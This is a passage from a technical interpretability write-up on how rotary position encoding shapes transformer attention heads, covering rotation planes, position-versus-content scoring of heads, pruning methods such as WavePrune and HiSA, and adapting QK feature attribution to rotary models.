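An apostrophe at offset 1 scores about 7, the start token scores about 2, and everything else scores between about 0 and −12. The apostrophe therefore gets about $e^5$, or 148, times as much attention as the start token. Without an apostrophe at offset 1, the start token gets the most attention. The head uses the fastest planes to detect whether the apostrophe is at offset 1.

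The preference for the start token comes largely from a slow plane, number 119, which turns by 0.0002 radians per token. In that plane, every query except the start token's own is roughly (−4.1, 11.3). The start token's key is roughly (−2.5, 1.3), and every other key is roughly (11.2, −3.5). Before any rotation, the dot products are

$$(-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9$$

for the start token and

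$$(-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5$$

for the others. Gemma divides both by 16, the square root of 256, so the plane puts the start token about 7 points ahead.

The start token has to keep this lead after the rotation, even when it is thousands of tokens back. Over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the plane turns by at most 1.64 radians, roughly a quarter of a circle. According to the rotary formula, the start token's dot product stays between 21 and 34 over that range, while the other tokens' dot products stay at or below −85. The plane can therefore be used to recognise the start token almost regardless of position.

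Barbero and colleagues prove that, for a head with a single plane, no content match is reliable at every distance. In a long enough text, the tokens can always be rearranged so that the target's vector, or a competitor's, turns far enough that the head loses its target.

They tested whether this matters in practice by training Gemma models with 2 billion parameters in which some planes do not turn at all. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples.

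| Planes that turn | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest planes did no harm and may have helped slightly. Stopping the fastest quarter did little harm on FlanV2 and none on Wikipedia, which is surprising if previous-token heads are important and depend on those planes. The fastest plane still turning after that change moves at 0.1 radians per token. It can form a peak at offset 1, but it needs about 92 times the amplitude of a plane that turns 1 radian per token to separate neighbouring tokens equally well. The model might use many such planes together, or it might get position information through the mask, and the perplexities don't show which.

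### Does rotary encoding make attention fade with distance?

According to Barbero and colleagues, Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding, justified its design differently, arguing that it makes attention decay as the distance between two tokens grows. This happens when the query and key start out aligned, for example when every entry of both is 1. Every plane then contributes its full amplitude at offset 0. As the offset grows, the planes fall out of phase and the score tends to drop, with some fluctuation.

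The previous-token head is already an exception, since its score rises between offsets 0 and 1. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that for any query and any offset, some key gives a score that peaks at that offset. They also consider queries and keys whose entries are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating such a vector does not change its distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\Delta)] = 0 \quad \text{for every offset } \Delta.$$

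The average score is zero at every distance, so it cannot decay. Simulations also show no clear decay, even when they repeat one random query and one random key throughout the text.

This disproves the claim that rotation alone causes decay, but a trained model's queries and keys are not independent random vectors. In *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider the average score at each offset over all the content a model might see. If queries and keys match positively on average, nearby offsets have a higher average score than very distant ones. In a 7-billion-parameter rotary model, their measure of the average match was positive for all of the roughly 1,000 pairs of positions they sampled, which were up to 64,000 tokens apart.

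Their theorem is narrower than the claim that attention decreases with distance. For a sufficiently large base $b$ and head dimension, it compares offsets between 1 and $b^{1/4}/8$ with offsets greater than $b$. With the base of 500,000 used in training, it compares offsets 2 and 3 with offsets beyond 500,000, but the longest test text had about 64,000 tokens. The theorem therefore leaves nearly all the offsets that matter in practice undecided, though the positive average match makes some bias towards nearby tokens plausible.

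The two results are compatible because Gaussian vectors have an average match of zero, which is the case that Wang and colleagues' theorem excludes. Whether a head's attention decays depends on the lengths and angles it has learned. A model's heads could favour nearby tokens on average while one head's attention peaks at offset 1 and another attends to the start token thousands of places back.

Developers often raise the base so that a model can handle longer texts, and the two groups also disagree about why this helps. Wang and colleagues argue that it helps by reducing the bias towards nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues think it helps because the slow planes turn even more slowly, so content matches survive over longer distances.

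### What happens when fast planes stop contributing at long range

If fast planes serve mainly to pick out nearby offsets, removing their contribution to the scores of distant keys should do a model little harm. Two methods from late 2026 test this. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops a plane's contribution once the offset is large enough for the plane to make a full turn, and HiSA drops it after a quarter turn.

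For a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, WavePrune keeps offsets 0 to 6, and HiSA keeps only offsets 0 and 1. Both sharpen the peak of the two-plane head, because the key at offset 7 loses the 9.60 points that the fast plane gave it. The previous token's weight rises from 0.88 to 0.98 under WavePrune and to 0.99 under HiSA.

Borbely and colleagues trained small models from scratch with HiSA and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. HiSA lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.906 to 2.880 at 135 million parameters, and from 2.587 to 2.575 at 360 million. The HiSA models computed only 29 percent of the usual products between query and key entries. Every cut-off they tried, from an eighth of a turn to a full turn, gave a lower loss than no cut-off.

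Du and colleagues applied WavePrune to five existing models without retraining and tested them on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks. The scores below are averages for texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Original | With WavePrune |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

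Removing so much of the score did no overall harm to four of the five models, though only Qwen3-8B gained much. Cutting well before a full turn, however, damaged Qwen3-8B. HiSA's models tolerate an earlier cut, presumably because they train with it from the start.

Du and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of near-repeats like the one at offset 64. They found such repeats in a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. The head actively uses only 7 of its 64 planes. On a hundred book extracts of 4,096 tokens, only about a tenth of its weights at offset 1 exceed 0.14. Its average attention is highest at offset 1, but much of it leaks to a series of larger offsets, and WavePrune removes these leaks.

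Du and colleagues also prove that when all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many offsets have scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This applies to the previous-token construction. It is consistent with the theorem that the construction can be arbitrarily sharp, because that theorem fixes the length of the text and lets the vectors grow, while Du and colleagues fix the vectors and let the text grow. A head can therefore be sharp at the text lengths used in training and less sharp in longer texts. The offsets that score close to the maximum can lie far beyond any practical text length when many planes are active, but they can come much sooner in a head that uses only a few.

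A small experiment supports this explanation. Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized rotary models on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so only nearby tokens matter. When they doubled the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the standard model retained 77 percent of its attention to tokens within 15 places, compared with 83 percent for the model with WavePrune.

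Ordinary training also seems to reduce the influence of fast planes at long range. Borbely and colleagues removed one plane's contribution at one range of distances and measured how much the heads' outputs changed. They then repeated the measurement, computing that contribution from a key at the same position in an unrelated document. In SmolLM-135M, a small open model trained on about 600 billion tokens, when a fast plane had turned by more than half a circle, the real key had less effect than the unrelated one in 87 to 95 percent of the combinations of layer and distance.

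This comparison tests for the effect of content, so it cannot detect purely position-driven behaviour. In the previous-token construction all keys are identical, so the real and unrelated keys would have the same effect. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the effects of the real contributions at different angles. Borbely and colleagues applied it to the 135-million-parameter model that they trained without HiSA. After 1 billion tokens of training, contributions from fast planes that had made more than two full turns had 4.6 percent of the influence of those that had turned by less than 45 degrees. By the end of training, at 2.7 billion tokens, the figure was 2.1 percent. In SmolLM-135M it is 0.5 percent.

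Most of this evidence agrees with the view that fast planes matter mainly at short range, but Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. Du and colleagues tested whether it could retrieve a fact hidden near the middle of a 32,000-token text. A head in layer 16 finds the fact mainly through a plane that completes a turn every 571 tokens, although the fact lies many turns away. When WavePrune removes this signal, the model fails to retrieve the fact. Other heads in the model behave similarly. Wider windows, pruning only the fastest planes or only certain layers, and further training with WavePrune all failed to restore the original performance. Du and colleagues have not established why Llama uses these planes over such distances when the other four models apparently do not need to.

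## How can a position-driven head be told from a content-driven one?

A head's attention pattern on one text rarely shows why it attends where it does. If a head at "sat" attends to "cat" in "The cat sat", it may be attending to the previous token or to a noun. Moving the words helps tell these apart, because a position-driven head keeps attending to the same place while a content-driven head follows the word.

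*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into definitions, using "symbolic" for content-driven behaviour. For one query and the tokens before it, let $s(k, j)$ be the query–key score that token $k$'s vector would get at position $j$. The head actually computes $s(1,1)$, $s(2,2)$ and so on, while the other scores belong to rearranged inputs. The head acts positionally on this input if $s(k,j)$ depends only on the position $j$, and symbolically if it depends only on the token $k$.

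The table shows two invented heads scoring four tokens before and after "dog" and "owl" change places.

| Position | Token before | Token after | Positional head, before | Positional head, after | Symbolic head, before | Symbolic head, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | dog | owl | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | fox | fox | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | owl | dog | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

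When "dog" moves from position 2 to position 4, the symbolic head's score of 6 moves with it, while the positional head's score of 6 stays at position 4 whichever word is there.

A head with no position encoding is symbolic on every input, because its score formula doesn't depend on $j$. GPT-2's formula doesn't contain $j$ either, because position is already in the vectors. If one permutes the vectors that a head reads, each position vector moves with its word, so even the previous-token head 4.11 counts as symbolic. If one permutes the words of the text and reruns the model, the position vectors stay in place, and 4.11 still attends one place back. Permuting vectors therefore detects only position applied inside the score, while permuting text also detects position stored in the residual stream.

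### Why a focused head cannot be both

If $s(k,j)$ depends on neither the token nor the position, all the scores are equal and the head spreads its attention evenly. Urrutia and colleagues prove that something similar holds for heads that are only close to both definitions. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, the difference between their actual scores splits in two:

$$s(j,j) - s(i,i) = \big[s(j,j) - s(i,j)\big] + \big[s(i,j) - s(i,i)\big].$$

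The first bracket changes only the token, so it is zero for a positional head. The second changes only the position, so it is zero for a symbolic head. If both brackets are small, the two tokens have nearly the same score.

Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{sym}}$ be the averages of the squared brackets over all pairs of tokens. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random is twice their variance. Together these give the exclusion principle:

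$$\text{Var}(\text{scores}) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}.$$

For the positional head in the table, the variance is about 5.2, $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is about 10.4.

The principle is weaker than its name suggests. It rules out a head with varied scores that is close to both definitions, but it allows a head that is far from both, such as one that adds a positional term to a content term of similar size. "Nearly constant" also means constant on average, so in a long text a small variance doesn't guarantee that attention is spread out. If one key among 1,000 scores 7 and the rest score 0, the variance is only 0.05, yet softmax gives that key 52 percent of the attention.

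### Scoring heads by swapping blocks of text

Real heads rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. They divide the input into blocks and average the attention weights within each block, which gives $(d_i, d_j)$ for blocks $i$ and $j$. Then they swap the two blocks and average again at the same two places, which gives $(d_i', d_j')$. The positional score is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and $(d_i, d_j)$, and the symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and the reversed pair, $(d_j, d_i)$. The final scores are averages over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

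Some made-up cases show how the scores behave.

| Averages before the swap | Averages after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.01) | (0.06, 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| (0.06, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.06) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| (0.02, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.02) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.06, 0.01) | (0.005, 0.005) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Evenly spread attention gives two perfect scores, as the exclusion principle would suggest. But the last row also has two high scores, although the head clearly attended more to one block before the swap and attended little to either afterwards. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, so the collapse in attention doesn't lower the scores.

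### What the scores show in five language models

The test prompts contain 256 lines, or blocks, such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. In this binding task, the model must connect each name with its attribute, and it could plausibly use position, content or both. Urrutia and colleagues picked nine evenly spaced lines, asked about each in turn, and made nine swaps per question. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and Qwen2-0.5B and 1.5B, which have 2,064 heads in total.

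In Gemma-2-2B, heads in the early layers tend to have high positional scores, and heads in the late layers tend to have high symbolic scores. The two scores are negatively correlated, which Urrutia and colleagues take as strong support for the exclusion principle. But the measure itself creates some of this correlation, which weakens the support. When two blocks start with different amounts of attention, a result close to the original pair must be further from the reversed pair.

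The labels also depend on which line the question is about. Symbolic behaviour predominates for questions about the first line, but positional behaviour gradually overtakes it as the question moves towards the last. A head's label therefore describes its behaviour on a particular prompt, and many heads could be labelled differently for another question.

Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotation plane as if it were a head of its own. Slow planes behave symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. Barbero and colleagues had seen this pattern in a few heads of Gemma 7B, and Urrutia and colleagues extend it to every head in the model they studied. One head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has high symbolic and positional scores. Most of its vector length is in the slowest planes, which accounts for the high symbolic score, but enough is in intermediate planes to make the positional score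 high too. High overall scores on both measures can therefore come from a mixture of behaviours as well as from even attention.

The fastest planes have high scores of both kinds in some heads, and Urrutia and colleagues conclude that these planes' attention is close to uniform. This seems to conflict with the previous-token head of Gemma 7B, which relies on the same planes. The test's design may explain part of the conflict, because it averages over lines of about six tokens. The fastest plane completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so the averaging would smooth out most of its peaks and troughs.

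The test is also poorly suited to detecting previous-token heads. It measures attention from the last token of the prompt, and the token before it belongs to the question and answer template, not to any of the nine lines that move. A perfect previous-token head would put almost no attention on those lines. The cosines would then describe how the head distributes the little attention that remains, which might follow position, content or neither.

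### Training a head with only one frequency

Frequency correlates with behaviour in these models. To test whether it also affects behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny transformers from scratch, each with one layer, one head and one rotation plane. They used two tasks and ten frequencies, ranging from no rotation to one full turn over the 33 input tokens.

In the index task, the last token is a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position. A symbolic head cannot solve it, because reordering the earlier tokens changes the correct answer but not the head's output. A positional head can solve it if it works like the rotary previous-token construction but rotates its query back by an amount that depends on the number.

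In the retrieval task, the last token is a symbol, and the model must find the earlier token that pairs this symbol with a number. A simple positional head fails because it keeps attending to the same place when the answer moves. A symbolic head can succeed by giving each symbol its own direction and applying no rotation.

As these arguments suggest, trained models with very slow planes failed at the index task, and those with faster planes failed at retrieval. In the models that learned the index task, the keys gathered in one direction and the queries fanned out at different angles, as in the theoretical solution. Only the frequency differed between models trained on the same task, so the experiment shows that frequency affects what a single head can learn. It is weaker evidence about large models, where a head has dozens of planes and can use the output of other heads.

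When the plane is too slow for the index task, accuracy is highest near the two ends of the text and lowest in the middle. A slow plane gives neighbouring positions almost the same score, and an answer in the middle has such neighbours on both sides, while an answer at either end has them on only one. With 32 keys, a highest possible score of 1, and a plane that makes half a turn over the text, an answer at the first position gets 6.4 percent of the attention and an answer in the middle gets 4.2 percent.

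When the plane rotates too fast for retrieval, the curve turns upside down. The rotation disturbs the match between symbols by an amount that depends on distance. The best compromise is to set the query's angle so that the match is accurate halfway along the text, which leaves the largest errors at the ends. Urrutia and colleagues prove both shapes for the attention weight on the answer, though their proof for retrieval covers only a simplified case with two different tokens.

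They note that the U-shape resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which large models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at either end. They did not test whether slow planes cause the effect in those models, though the resemblance makes it plausible.

### How the two behaviours develop, and how they cope with length

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) tracked the two scores during training, averaged over many inputs, in models with 12 layers and one head per layer. In the number task, each number is how many places the model must step back, and after up to four steps it reaches the letter it must return. The letter task has the same structure, but the model follows matching letters instead of counting places.

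At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform and both scores were high. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, each head had become pure, with one score high and the other low. The letter task required only symbolic heads, while the number task also required positional heads, which carry out the steps before symbolic heads pass the result on through later layers.

The positional heads in the number task attend two places back at the token "2" and five places back at "5", so unlike previous-token heads, they have no fixed offset. The content of the query determines where they attend, but they are positional by definition because the content of the keys makes no difference. A head can therefore be positional even if its preferred offsets vary with the input.

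Positional heads of this kind also work less well on longer inputs. In a head with one plane and vectors of length 1, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for an input of $n$ tokens, because of the same near-repeats that blur a previous-token head in long texts. This limit is about 0.07 for 17 tokens, the length used in training, and 0.00003 for 850 tokens. A symbolic head with no rotation has no such limit, although softmax still spreads its attention over more tokens.

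The 2026 study by Urrutia and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant tokens before the part of the input that contained the answer. The letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy at lengths of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely worked beyond its training length. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off showed a similar contrast on simplified versions of the tasks. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10 percent on the number task and above 65 percent on the letter task. These results fit the theory, but accuracy alone cannot show that positional heads caused the failures, since a large model might fail at counting backwards for other reasons.

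### Heads that need both signals

Some tasks require position and content together. Urrutia and colleagues study one in which a symbol occurs twice before the query, paired with a different number each time, and the model must return the later pair. The model needs content to find the two candidates and position to choose between them. They prove that a simple one-head model cannot solve the task if its head is purely positional or purely symbolic. In practice, models with a single plane also failed. Two planes are enough. One matches the symbols without rotating, and the other rotates slowly and adds a bonus for being near the query. The bonus must stay small, or a nearby token with the wrong symbol will outscore a distant one with the right symbol.

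A swap test gives inconsistent results for this head. Swapping the two copies of the symbol leaves attention at the later position, because both copies have the same key, so the head looks positional. If the later copy is swapped with an unrelated token just after it, attention follows the symbol and the head looks symbolic. The average result depends on how many swaps of each kind the test includes.

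A head that requires both a certain position and certain content, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, has the problem shown in the last row of the swap table. Moving the apostrophe away from offset 1 can leave almost no attention on either swapped block, and the head then gets two fairly high scores. The scores alone would not distinguish it from a head that spreads its attention widely, so one would also have to compare how much attention the blocks received before and after the swap.

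### Splitting activations into position and content

A different approach leaves the input in order and separates position from content by averaging. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, introduced a version for language models, and *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts it to models that process images. Such a model cuts an image into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. The method writes the activation at patch $p$ of image $x$ as

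$$a_p(x) = \mu + P_p + C_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions. $P_p$ is the average at position $p$ over all images, minus $\mu$, and is treated as the positional part. The remainder, $C_p(x)$, is treated as content. This is a form of analysis of variance, a standard way to divide the variation in data among its sources.

Each query–key score then splits into pairings such as content with content or content with position, as GPT-2's first-layer score does. The method also uses singular value decomposition to break the head's QK matrix into 64 modes. Each mode links one query direction to one key direction and contributes to the score independently of the others. One can then measure how much of each mode's strength comes from each pairing.

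The study applied the method to 5,000 images and two 12-layer models, one trained with labelled images and the other, DINOv2, without labels. In both, pairings of content with content were the strongest, followed by pairings of content with position. At every layer, DINOv2 used more content-position pairing than the other model. Most modes specialised in one type of information, but some linked content to position, for example by connecting certain places in the image with certain parts of an object.

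A split into pairings gives mixed cases their own category, which the swap test lacks. The number-task head, for example, combines content in the query with position in the keys. Swapping the keys would make it look purely positional, whereas the split could reveal the role of the query's content. The study partly loses this advantage because it averages the two directions of the mixed pairing and so doesn't report whether the content was in the query or the key.

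To check the split, the study trained linear probes to predict a patch's position. They were almost perfect on the full activations in early layers and no better than chance on the content part. The chance result follows almost automatically from the method, because subtracting the average at each position gives every position the same average content vector, which leaves no difference in averages for a linear probe of this kind to use. A more flexible probe might still find position in the content part, for example if activations vary more at the centre of an image than at its edges.

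The remainder can also contain interactions between position and content. If a model writes a vector only when an eye appears near the top of an image, averaging over images captures little of it, and most of the vector ends up in $C_p(x)$. Song and Zhong's version separates the average for each text from a final residual that contains such higher-order effects, which makes them easier to see.

The strengths are also measured before softmax. Any pairing with the overall average $\mu$ on the key side adds the same amount to every key's score, so it can be large without affecting attention.

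The method's main limitation for current language models is that it relies on position being represented in the activations. This suits the two vision models, which add learned position vectors at the input. In the first layer of a rotary model, $P_p$ would be close to zero even for a head that always attends to the previous token.

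## What do feature-based attributions leave out about position?

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows which token information came from, but not why a head attended to that token. For example, Kamath and colleagues ask Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offer 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B", and the graph contains an edge from "B" features at the option's label to the output "B". This edge doesn't explain why the model chose B, because a wrong answer of "C" could have come from the same kind of edge at the label "C".

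The attribution graph leaves out which heads carried the information and why those heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues use head loadings to identify the heads and QK attributions to explain their attention.

### Head loadings

In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can join features that are many layers apart, and information can take many routes through the attention heads between them. If a model has 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one of them at each layer or bypass them all, which gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes across three layers. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, so dividing an edge among them soon becomes impractical.

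Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and joining only features in adjacent layers. An edge between two tokens can then pass through several heads side by side, but never through a chain of them. Write $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ for their vectors, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ for the value and output matrices of head $h$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

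$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s)\, A_h ,$$

where $A_h$ is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. Each term in the sum is one head's loading on that edge.

Suppose the factors other than $A_h$ multiply to 3. A head that gives the source token a weight of 0.88 then has a loading of 2.64, while one that spreads its attention evenly over eight tokens has a loading of 0.375. The recorded weight already includes any effect of position, so the loading is correct even if nobody can explain the weight. With this method, however, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may describe only the prompt at hand.

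### Writing a score as a sum over features

To explain the weight itself, one has to go back to the query–key score. A sparse autoencoder writes the stream at the query token as

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + r_q ,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant vector called the bias, and $r_q$ is the error. The stream at the key token has the same form, with activations $c_j$ and error $r_k$. Substituting both sums into $s = x_q^\top M x_k$, with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, gives

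$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\, f_i^\top M f_j + \sum_i a_i\, f_i^\top M b + \sum_j c_j\, b^\top M f_j + b^\top M b + E .$$

$E$ collects every product that involves an error:

$$E = r_q^\top M x_k + (x_q - r_q)^\top M r_k .$$

If a hundred features are active at each token, the sum has 10,000 feature–feature terms, 200 feature–bias terms and one bias–bias term. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and identify the features involved. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, they first apply a linear approximation of that step to the feature vectors.

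*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, in a model trained on the board game Othello. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) made a similar split using dictionaries for a head's queries and keys, and noted that the split also works for the difference between two tokens' scores.

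On the multiple-choice prompt, the terms show why the heads attend to the correct answer, which the graph left unexplained. The query-side bias interacts with "correct answer" features at the keys, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Query-side features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option, and report that the results support it.

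The list explains a score rather than an attention weight. The terms that pair a query feature with the key-side bias and the bias–bias term are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. They could top the list without affecting where the head attends. A head might also attend to one token mainly because negative terms lower the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can find these negative terms by inspecting other keys, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

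### Inserting the rotation

The formula assumes that one matrix $M$ applies to every pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for rotary encoding, which changes the matrix according to position. They say their approach extends to all the common kinds of attention they know of, but they don't write out the rotary version.

It requires only one substitution. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, writes the rotation at position $m$ as a single matrix $R_m$, with a two-by-two block for each rotation plane. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the score is

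$$s = (R_m W_Q x_q)^\top (R_n W_K x_k) .$$

Only the offset $\Delta = m - n$ affects the score, so the two rotations combine into one, and the rotary version of $M$ is

$$M_\Delta = W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K .$$

$M_\Delta$ replaces $M$ in every term of the sum, including the error terms. Some terms that softmax would otherwise cancel can now differ between keys.

| Term | What can make it differ between keys, without rotation | With rotation |
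|---|---|---|
| Feature–feature | The keys' features | The keys' features and their offsets |
| Query feature, key bias | Nothing | The offsets |
| Query bias, key feature | The keys' features | The keys' features and their offsets |
| Bias–bias | Nothing | The offsets |

For any one pair of tokens, the terms still add up exactly to the score. But a term's size doesn't show how much it depends on the offset between the tokens. Suppose two pairs of features each contribute 6 at offset 1, where both contributions peak. The first pair interacts through a plane that turns by 0.001 radians per token, and the second through a plane that turns by 1 radian per token. If the key moves to offset 4, the first contribution stays at 6.0 while the second falls to −5.9.

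### Can the effect of the offset be separated from content?

One way to separate these cases is to compare a term with its average over offsets. The steps that follow are a derivation from the rotary formula, not a result from the literature. Write $t(\Delta)$ for one term, with the features and their activations held fixed, and consider the $N$ offsets from 0 to $N - 1$:

$$t(\Delta) = \bar t + \big[t(\Delta) - \bar t\,\big], \qquad \bar t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\delta=0}^{N-1} t(\delta) .$$

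The average $\bar t$ is the contribution the two features would make if the offset were unknown. The remainder in brackets is what this particular offset adds. Over the eight offsets from 0 to 7, the slow pair's contribution of 6 splits into an average of 6.00 and a remainder of 0.00, and the fast pair's contribution of 6 splits into 0.95 and 5.05.

The split depends on the range of offsets. A plane that turns by 0.001 radians per token completes a turn in about 6,283 tokens, and over that range the slow pair's average is also close to zero. In an unlimited text, every plane that turns at all would average to zero, and the whole score would count as an effect of the offset. So one has to choose a range, such as the offsets available in the prompt.

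A second difficulty arises when one compares two keys, which is what softmax does. Without rotation, the comparison is simple. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined why head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to one name rather than another, and wrote the difference in score as

$$\Delta s = x_q^\top M (x_1 - x_2) .$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the stream vectors at the two names. Because the same matrix applies to both, one can subtract the keys first and then split the result into parts. The largest contributions came from two heads in layer 9 on the query side and the first layer's MLP on the key side. Any position information in GPT-2's stream would be part of $x_1 - x_2$ too. In a rotary head, the difference is

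$$x_q^\top (M_{\Delta_1} x_1 - M_{\Delta_2} x_2) ,$$

and no common matrix is left to factor out. The two keys differ in content and in offset at once.

Suppose a head at "Sally" scores the two preceding tokens in "visiting Aunt Sally", and each token would get these made-up scores at either offset.

| Token | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 8 | 2 |
| visiting | 3 | 1 |

"Aunt" at offset 1 scores 8 and "visiting" at offset 2 scores 1, a difference of 7. If the word changes first, replacing "Aunt" with "visiting" at offset 1 lowers the score by 5, and moving "visiting" to offset 2 lowers it by another 2, so content accounts for 5 of the 7 points. If the offset changes first, moving "Aunt" to offset 2 lowers the score by 6, and replacing it with "visiting" lowers it by another 1, so content accounts for only 1 point.

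The two answers differ by the interaction between content and offset:

$$I = s(1, \Delta_1) - s(2, \Delta_1) - s(1, \Delta_2) + s(2, \Delta_2) ,$$

where $s(1, \Delta_2)$ is the score the first key would get at the second key's offset. In the example, $I$ is 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4. Using averages and remainders does not remove the ambiguity, because the remainder depends on the key's features as well as its offset. Averaging over just these two offsets gives 3 points to content and 4 to the offset, which amounts to dividing the interaction equally. That is a convention, and a different range of offsets would give a different division.

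The interaction between content and offset can account for the whole effect. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head gives a score of about 7 to an apostrophe at offset 1 and low scores to nearly everything else. If an apostrophe at offset 5, a letter at offset 1 and a letter at offset 5 all scored −6, the apostrophe at offset 1 would lead the letter at offset 5 by 13 points. Starting from the apostrophe at offset 1, all 13 points would be attributed to whichever is changed first, the content or the offset. The high score requires both, so neither attribution is a fair description. Giving the interaction as a third number would be more informative than including it in one of the other two.

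The problem disappears if the effects of content and offset add. This could happen if the keys differ only in planes that rotate very little over the length of the text, and all share a component in the planes that rotate quickly. The feature terms would then contain the effect of content, and the bias–bias term that of the offset.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) face a similar ambiguity in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, but they do not separate out the rotation. They split a query into a part that encodes an item's order in a list, a part that encodes its identity, and a remainder. When the directions for order and identity overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever part they remove first. They remove order first because it occupies fewer dimensions, and they state that the result depends on this choice.

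### A previous-token head has no features to show

The two-plane previous-token head from the rotary construction has no such ambiguity, since all its keys are the same. Its stream vectors can be identical too, in which case a dictionary can reconstruct them exactly without any features by storing the common vector as its bias $b$. The term $b^\top M_\Delta b$ then equals the whole score, and every other term in the QK attribution is zero.

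With the rotation, this term is 20.00 at offset 1 and lower at every other offset, and the previous token gets 0.88 of the attention among eight tokens. If the attribution omits the rotation, the term is $b^\top M b$ for every key, or 15.35, which is the head's true score at offset 0. Softmax turns eight equal scores into weights of 1/8 each, so the attribution would show no preference for any token. An analyst who discarded the bias–bias term as a constant would have no part of the score left.

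Missing rotation is easy to detect by comparing the attributed total with the model's real score. The total is 4.65 too low at offset 1 and 15.70 too high at offset 4, even though the dictionary makes no error.

Splitting the term into an average and a remainder works well here, although both values depend on the range of offsets averaged. Over eight offsets, the average is 11.02 and the remainder at offset 1 is 8.98. Over 64 offsets, the average is 0.29 and the remainder at offset 1 is 19.71. The choice of range doesn't affect the explanation of the head's attention, because all the keys share the same average and softmax cancels it. The remainders alone produce the weight of 0.88 among the eight tokens.

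A trained dictionary might represent some of what the tokens have in common with features that are active on nearly every token, rather than with its bias. The list would then show only interactions between these generic features. Any position information in the stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct ends up in the error terms, where it has no label.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes several kinds of attention head in terms of features. He describes both what an induction head copies and where it attends, but for a previous-token head he describes only the copying, which turns a feature for X into a feature for "the previous token was X". It would be hard to use features to describe where the head attends if, as in the construction, no feature is responsible for that.

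### "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues use features to explain previous-token heads in a prompt where Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". They first ask why heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". The QK attributions suggest that these heads combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles.

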